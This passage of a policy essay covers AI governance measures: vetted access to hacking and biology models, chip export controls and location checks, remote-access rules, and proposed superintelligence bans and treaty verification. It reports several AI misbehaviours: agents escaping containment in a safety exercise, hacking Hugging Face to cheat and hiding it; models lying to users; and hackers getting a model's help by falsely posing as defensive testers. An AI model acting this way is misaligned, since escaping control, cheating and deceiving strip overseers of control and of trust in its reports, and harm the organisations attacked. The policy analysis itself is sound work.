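Regulators can limit this by targeting the companies through which people reach AI services. In March 2026 Australia's regulator warned that it might act against app stores and search engines that give access to AI services that don't comply.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, dismisses age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. The evidence on evasion supports part of this, but the four companion services had been free to add better safeguards for years, and parental controls do little for children whose parents don't turn them on. Australia's approach of restricting particular material seems the better compromise because it puts pressure on companies without affecting most adults.

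### Vetted access to hacking and biology tools

AI companies have also begun to check the identity of adults who want access to their models' most dangerous capabilities. Defenders and criminals both want models that find flaws in software, and they may type the same request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations, partly by pretending to work for a security firm doing defensive testing. A model can't verify such a claim from the conversation alone, which is the best argument for checking who the user is.

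OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply on behalf of whole teams, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. Anthropic was far more selective in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The same month OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organisations in the United States with a legitimate research purpose and adequate safety and security controls.

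An individual typically provides an identity document and a selfie, while an organisation may have to describe its work and its security. The company may also insist on monitoring how customers use the model, which can leave a vetted user with less privacy than an ordinary one. OpenAI, for example, warned that it might restrict its most permissive models for customers whose privacy settings prevent it from seeing how they use the models.

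Compared with a full ban, this arrangement lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Like a licence, it intrudes mainly on people who apply. But it favours large and well-known organisations. Many people in computer security use pseudonyms. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program under one would have to give up that anonymity or go without the tool, even though attackers can exploit flaws in that program just as they can in Apple's. Students and freelancers may have no employer to vouch for them, and some applicants live in countries the company doesn't serve.

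Vetting can also let the wrong people in. An identity document doesn't show what its owner intends, and a criminal can buy or steal an approved account. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Even perfect vetting would restrict only capabilities that people can't get elsewhere. Someone OpenAI turns away can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot filtered its training data. Vetted access therefore mainly gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

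The companies also decide who deserves that head start, and a rejected applicant has little recourse. A government could publish the criteria and let people appeal, as it can when it licenses explosives. That would be fairer to the pseudonymous volunteer, but it might also give the state a list of everyone who asked for a hacking tool.

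## Controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Governments try to control AI hardware mainly because it can't be downloaded. Someone whom OpenAI turns away can download another company's model, but training one takes thousands of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the standard case for controlling them. Chips make large AI projects easy to detect, and because they are physical goods, a seller can refuse to supply them. Officials can count chips and measure their computing power, and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features.

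Leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so rules about them mostly affect companies. Those companies have trade secrets to protect and process data about ordinary people, such as hospital patients.

Hardware controls work only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that small models and training spread over many sites could escape oversight designed for large clusters.

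### American export controls and smuggling

An export control is a supply ban that depends on the destination. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023, the rule has also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a firm with its headquarters in Beijing needs a licence for chips in its Malaysian data centre. Officials reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

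Regulators rate each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Compute Law Blog reports that in January 2026 the government relaxed the rule for direct exports of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials now decide export applications for these chips case by case. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, is under both limits. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, well over the TPP limit.

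Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used reports of individual cases and other indirect evidence to estimate that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* traced at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews.

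The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. Its data indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because newer chips draw more power and do far more work.

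These estimates cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but all are inferences from the part of a hidden trade that investigators could see. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. At typical prices, this one alleged scheme would involve tens of thousands of chips, which makes the higher estimates easier to believe.

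### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export officers can check a shipment's paperwork, but they have trouble finding out where a chip is a year later. Location verification would provide evidence of the chip's location from the chip itself.

Suppose a licence allows a chip to go to Singapore. To check that the chip is there, a trusted server in Singapore sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The nearest large Chinese island, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

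The time a chip takes to reply to a server sets a maximum distance between them, because the chip can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. That distance is the radius of a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. The circles are usually much larger than they need to be because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the most direct route.

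The check can therefore usually distinguish between countries without pinpointing the building a chip is in, which is what a regulator concerned about privacy would want. It works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Slow connections also cause problems for honest owners. If a data centre on a remote Indonesian island takes 20 milliseconds to answer, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, but the delay doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled it.

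The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. As an alternative, they describe sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras, which governments could do immediately. But inspectors who walk through a data centre learn much more about its owner than they would from measuring a signal delay.

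### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within six months. A House committee approved a looser version in March 2026. The text of that version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. That worry is sensible, but the quoted passage doesn't prevent the department from requiring surprise visits.

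Chip tracking is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it the same week. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told them that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Faisal (2026) describes Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* as the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed.

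The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster and the trade association both have an interest in the answer, but Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in.

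Three companies that develop location technology also support the bill. They told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, and acknowledged that they would profit from it.

Security is a stronger objection to on-chip controls than feasibility. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way in, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip. The comparison doesn't fit a simple location check. The Clipper chip gave the government a way to decrypt people's conversations, while a location check reveals roughly where a chip is and when it was switched on.

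But Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip's owner would have to verify the licence before connecting the chip. A state that can refuse such a licence can in effect switch the chip off. Attackers would have a reason to steal that power, and a government could use it to shut down a newspaper's data centre. Nvidia's warning is much stronger against the planned bill than against the one now before Congress.

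China suspected tracking before Congress acted. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden location trackers in some server shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

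Supporters can reply that a signal-delay check is far less intrusive than a hidden tracker, and that Nvidia could publish the software so that customers could see what it reports. This should satisfy most buyers in allied countries, but not customers who fear that a later update could change what the software reports. The customers subject to the checks will also mostly be lawful ones in places like Germany and India.

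### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country over the internet. For years American export law allowed this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

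The Commerce Department first proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

That proposal had the same flaw as an age check, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Most of those customers rent a small machine to run a website. The reporting duty was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department appears never to have finalised the rule.

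The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips.

The department acted before the Senate did. Its new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence too. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American-owned companies there are exempt. (It refers throughout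 to "Super Intelligence", but only because a presidential order has put that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The threshold for significant computing power is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, in one data centre or several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 H100 chips, each with a TPP of about 15,800. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour per chip would cost about $1.1 million a month.

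The new rule intrudes on privacy far less than the 2024 proposal, because no private individual rents computing power on that scale by accident. Data centres must investigate who owns their large customers, including indirect Chinese owners, so they will investigate some companies that turn out to have no connection with China. They don't have to investigate a person who runs a small website.

Companies that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared. This is good evidence that providers take the rule seriously, but it doesn't show how much computing power Chinese developers have lost, since some may find it elsewhere. The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to have a licensing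 rule for remote access, so a later administration couldn't simply drop licensing.

### What a cloud company can tell from the bill

A cloud company can estimate the size of a customer's training run without reading the customer's files, because it knows how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long.

Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could do about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The provider can conclude that the customer may well have passed the European threshold. It can also be sure the customer did not reach 10²⁶ on those machines, because even in faster 8-bit arithmetic the chips could do no more than about 8.2 × 10²⁵.

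The bill for rented chips can't show what they were used for. The same 8,000 chips might have been used to train one large model, train fifty small ones, forecast the weather or answer questions from millions of chatbot users. Other records give a little more information about how the chips were used.

| What the provider can record | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | The most computation the customer can have used | The customer may rent from other companies too |
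| Power use | Weeks of steady, heavy use suggest training; a daily rise and fall suggests chatbot users | A busy service with users in every time zone also looks steady |
| Traffic between chips | Constant, heavy exchanges suggest one large model in training | Some scientific simulations do the same |
| Owner and payment details | Who is responsible for the work | The customer may be reselling the chips to somebody else |

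Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, makes it harder to distinguish training from serving customers. The model spends much of this stage generating answers for software to grade, and a chip doing this looks much like one generating answers for customers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably classify a chip's work if a government were trying to hide it. They think temporary access to the customer's code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples, but that access gives up much of the privacy the measurements were meant to protect.

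The American rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for social media users. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes, but its provider needs a licence if the retailer uses them to train a chatbot. The provider can ask what the chips are for and put the answer in the contract, but to check the answer it would have to look more closely at the customer's work.

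### Checks that reveal less

Sastry and colleagues listed threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power among the risks of controlling computing power. They recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and developing technology that can check compliance without exposing the work being done. They also wanted governments to reserve such controls for risks that justify acting in advance, review the list of controlled technology regularly, and set legal limits on the officials who use the controls. Several of the paper's lead authors worked at or were affiliated with OpenAI, but the limits they proposed would protect small developers at least as much as large ones.

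Governments have adopted the first recommendation. The November rule's threshold leaves out everyone who rents a few hundred chips or fewer, and the European threshold for systemic risk leaves out nearly every model that a university trains.

The technology is less advanced. Location checks are the closest to general use, since Nvidia already offers customers a tool that could show which country a chip is in. The company's recent chips also support confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of the machine and produces a signed statement identifying the program. A customer could use this to prove that it ran an approved program without revealing its data. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. In October 2025, university researchers with physical access to a server showed that inexpensive equipment could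 defeat the protections these statements rely on. Confidential computing can still protect a customer's data from a cloud company's snooping, but it is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the owner of the building, because the owner has physical access to the machines.

Other methods are further from use. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the customer's work and compare the results, but this would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Engineers could attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record what the chip does and reveal only whether that activity complied with the rule. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. No export rule relies on such a processor yet.

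They also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, which requires no access to the customer's code. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connections would be fast enough to send out a chatbot's answers but far too slow to train a large model efficiently across many groups. A regulator would have to inspect the cables occasionally but would not need to see the data they carried. The owner could no longer do lawful large-scale work on those machines, so the method suits chips that somebody has already agreed to use only for running models.

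Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Until that research succeeds, governments depend on inspections, company records and employees who report violations. These can work well, but regulators who want more certainty have to ask for more access.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to limit governments' power to restrict computing. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a Right to Compute Act, which requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This standard is close to strict scrutiny, the demanding test that the Supreme Court declined to apply to age checks in *Paxton*.

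The act defines computing resources to include software as well as chips. If Montana's officials tried to take the voice-cloning program Parrot from Maria's laptop, she wouldn't have to persuade a court that the program was speech, as she would under *Stanley*. She could argue that the state should punish people who use cloned voices for fraud instead of taking the program. The officials could reply that the act lists preventing fraud among the compelling interests, but they would still have to show that a narrower rule wasn't enough.

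The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has since adopted a version, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have proposed their own. Supporters see computing as a tool for exercising older rights to property and free expression. That argument is persuasive for a laptop but weaker for a large company's cluster of 100,000 chips, where mistakes could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Montana's act doesn't distinguish between the two by size, although it lets the state require safety plans for critical infrastructure controlled by AI and act against nuisances from data centres.

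Such laws pose little threat to the controls on chips, because federal law overrides state law. Montana can't exempt a local data centre from an export rule or from the Chip Security Act. Montana's law could matter more if a city or a state agency tried to register powerful computers or identify everyone who rents one. Even then, a later legislature can pass a conflicting law. Supporters of such laws in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment, which would also bind future legislators.

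## Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

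The statement doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the prohibition. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty to show what enforcement might involve. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would apply only in the United States.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. They want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control, according to their press release, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). One of their reasons was an incident at Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find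 answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hide their cheating.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

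A pause without a fixed end date gives the president much control over how long it lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, would also have the department monitor the most capable systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence that is built. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

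### Would existing models count?

The early summary defines a superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This standard is much lower than the one in MIRI's treaty, which defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

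The summary's definition, read literally, probably covers the leading models already on sale. They translate dozens of languages, write software, solve difficult mathematics and summarise contracts at least as well as a typical adult, which most people would consider a broad range. A company could argue that the comparison should be with experts. It could also argue that its model still fails at long projects, but the definition requires only a broad range of tasks, so a model can fail at some and still be covered.

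Before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar raised its standard from "match" to "exceed". A system now has to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That change matters less than the word "most", because a court can't decide whether a model is better at most tasks without a list of tasks. In a hypothetical case, prosecutors list 100 exam questions, translations and programming puzzles, and a model beats the typical adult on 85. The company lists 100 pieces of paid work, such as organising a conference or managing a building project, and the model beats the typical adult on 30. Both lists consist of cognitive tasks, so a 20-year sentence could depend on which list the jury accepted.

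A separate part of the bill covers many more systems. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such characteristics, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

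Reason argues that the ban would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and quotes a press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a system that automates the research would fall under the ban either way.

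The deception trait covers even more systems. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive people, and Scher and colleagues describe current models that lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

The sponsors' best reply is that nobody should read one clause in a way that defeats the rest of the bill. If every capable model were already illegal, the department would have hardly anything to charter. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A judge might therefore interpret the traits narrowly, but developers could not find out without risking prison.

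The ban on possession could also affect ordinary people, since someone who keeps an open-weight model on a laptop may possess a system with one of the six traits. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, people are generally reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial risk, so a hobbyist who had read about the bill and kept the model might count as reckless. Police would have to search homes and devices to find such people. The sponsors could avoid this by limiting the possession offence to companies, or to systems that the department had publicly named.

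### Prospects in Congress

The bill at first faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will expire before they take over in January, so Casar would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could still veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

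In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract some Republicans. The September bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it. A definition would be hard to write, because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code for the next ones. To enforce a ban, the government would need to see how companies use AI internally, though this monitoring would mainly affect a few companies and their staff.

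The September bill has some support inside the industry. Fortune reports that a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team endorsed it, as did a Google DeepMind engineer in a personal capacity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a campaign group that supports a similar ban in Britain, says it is also working with legislators in other countries.

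### The treaty's limits on training

A ban in one country might not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft treaty therefore has those two countries lead a coalition that would try to bring in every other state, using sanctions if necessary.

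The treaty restricts training runs according to how much computation they use.

| Computation used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it | Two weeks to four years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than four years |

The upper limit is one-tenth of the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a company could train either under the bill's pause but not under the treaty. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

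Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies, universities and some hospitals, but hardly any households. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might let them visit less often.

The limit of 16 makes sense alongside the limits on training. An H100 might do 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 16 of them would do 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching 10²² in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. By then a secret project's model would probably be badly outdated.

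But a violator could combine several small sites. Fifty sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ in about a month if all 800 chips worked together without losing speed. Today, slow connections between the sites would make this much less efficient. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken the treaty, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists them among the research governments might want to prohibit for that reason.

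The coalition would also have to find the chips that people already own. Chip makers' sales records and the location checks that Congress is considering would help, but Scher and colleagues would also use intelligence agencies, domestic police, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They don't want to rely on owners to report their chips, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

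### Why the treaty also restricts research

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needs 16 chips today would need about five in a year, fewer than two in two years, and one after about two and a half years. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, which is closer to a more recent estimate, the job would need only one chip after about a year and a half.

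The limits on training would weaken at the same rate. In about four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one, 10²² FLOP could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen chips could then train such a model in two weeks, and no approval would be needed.

If governments kept lowering the limits, the limits would eventually cover ordinary people's computers. Two or three of the best gaming cards already have about as much computing power, on paper, as one H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They therefore want to restrict the research that would make those computers dangerous, though they admit that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

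An average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Another jump of that size could undermine the treaty before governments could respond. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that counting chips would no longer help.

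The treaty would forbid research that makes general AI more capable, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. It would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The distinction is easy to apply to extreme cases but hard to apply to those in between. For example, a method that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans may work just as well for a general model, and its inventor may not know until somebody tries it.

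The United States already restricts some research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and a 1951 law lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. But enforcing secrecy against the press has proved difficult. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would face the same problem, along with the argument from the encryption cases that source code is speech. Courts might accept a ban that covered only a few clearly dangerous methods, but a general requirement to get permission before publishing machine learning research would be much harder to defend.

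### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher examines how governments could tell whether people were obeying a research ban, without deciding what the ban should cover. He describes 28 mechanisms and groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. The table instead sorts them by what they would expose or control.

| What is exposed or controlled | Mechanisms | Who is mainly affected |
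|---|---|---|
| Very little (4) | Channels for whistleblowers; public statements by leaders; education for researchers; signed assurances from several employees | People whom a whistleblower names |
| Companies' chips, code, models and records (13) | Checks on chip design and on chip factories; tests of models; record-keeping; resident auditors; automated code review; review of training methods and of training data; classification of what chips are doing; lists of approved models; three measures to stop dangerous models and methods from appearing or spreading | AI and chip companies, mostly their trade secrets |
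| Researchers' ideas and answers (3) | Registration of research plans; review before publication; interviews | Researchers, including those whose work is lawful |
| Researchers' behaviour (4) | Monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices; lie detectors; sting operations | Researchers and people whom undercover agents approach |
| Private files and conversations (4) | Search warrants; spying on known targets; spying to discover unknown ones; scanning what people ask AI models and what the models answer | Suspects, people close to them and users of AI services |

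Encouraging whistleblowers is one of the most promising options and the least intrusive, because nobody loses any privacy until there is a specific accusation to investigate. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crime 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

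Searches are more intrusive, but they can target particular suspects. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that a country can't refuse. No government has requested one, so the treaty is weak evidence that such inspections would work.

Monitoring at work would change a researcher's daily life much more. Inspectors would oversee software on her work devices, and in the strictest version she would work in a sealed facility and leave her phone outside. Many people with access to military secrets accept similar conditions, but they chose jobs that involve secrets, whereas a university lecturer in statistics might be on the list because her expertise was relevant. Scher also includes lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs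 to be reliable for screening.

Inspecting AI conversations would affect the most people. If a model can do forbidden research, governments have to make sure that nobody uses it for that, so classifiers would check users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers. AI companies already run classifiers like this for other purposes, and Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that a company checks everything would be much harder. A student's request for help with machine-learning homework might also look a lot like forbidden research.

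Scher wants automated systems to do most of this work and pass a case to a human only when necessary. An automated code reviewer could report that a program contained a new training method without showing the program to the inspectors. That would protect trade secrets well if the reviewer were accurate. But the inspectors would need to know that the company had given the reviewer all the code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

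### Research that fits on eight chips

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, studied how much computing power researchers had needed to develop the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half of the methods took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is half the number the treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. The corresponding figure for total computation was about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight chips could do in under three days at the speed assumed above.

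The finding is especially credible because it makes MIRI's own proposal harder to enforce. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Eight chips cost far more than most people would spend on a computer, but they fit in a single server and use no more electricity than a few household ovens.

Small experiments are not enough to produce a powerful model, though. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger runs, and researchers have found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. A secret group would therefore want to test its ideas on a large cluster, where inspectors would review training methods under the treaty. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. These inspections seem to be the best protection against small secret groups,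 but they don't work against a state with a large secret data centre.

A ban could be a great success even if the police never found a small cluster, because the law itself would also discourage research. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut the effort put into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a job that needs 16 chips would take about 25 years to shrink to one chip, instead of two and a half.

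The estimate is speculative, as Scher says, and it becomes less convincing as AI takes over more of the research. A law can frighten scientists into changing careers, but it can't deter copies of an AI model in this way. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He also notes, though, that there are fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI system closely than to monitoring a person. That is true of a system working alone in a company's data centre, but if people talk to the system, inspectors would also read their conversations.

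### Could the treaty hold?

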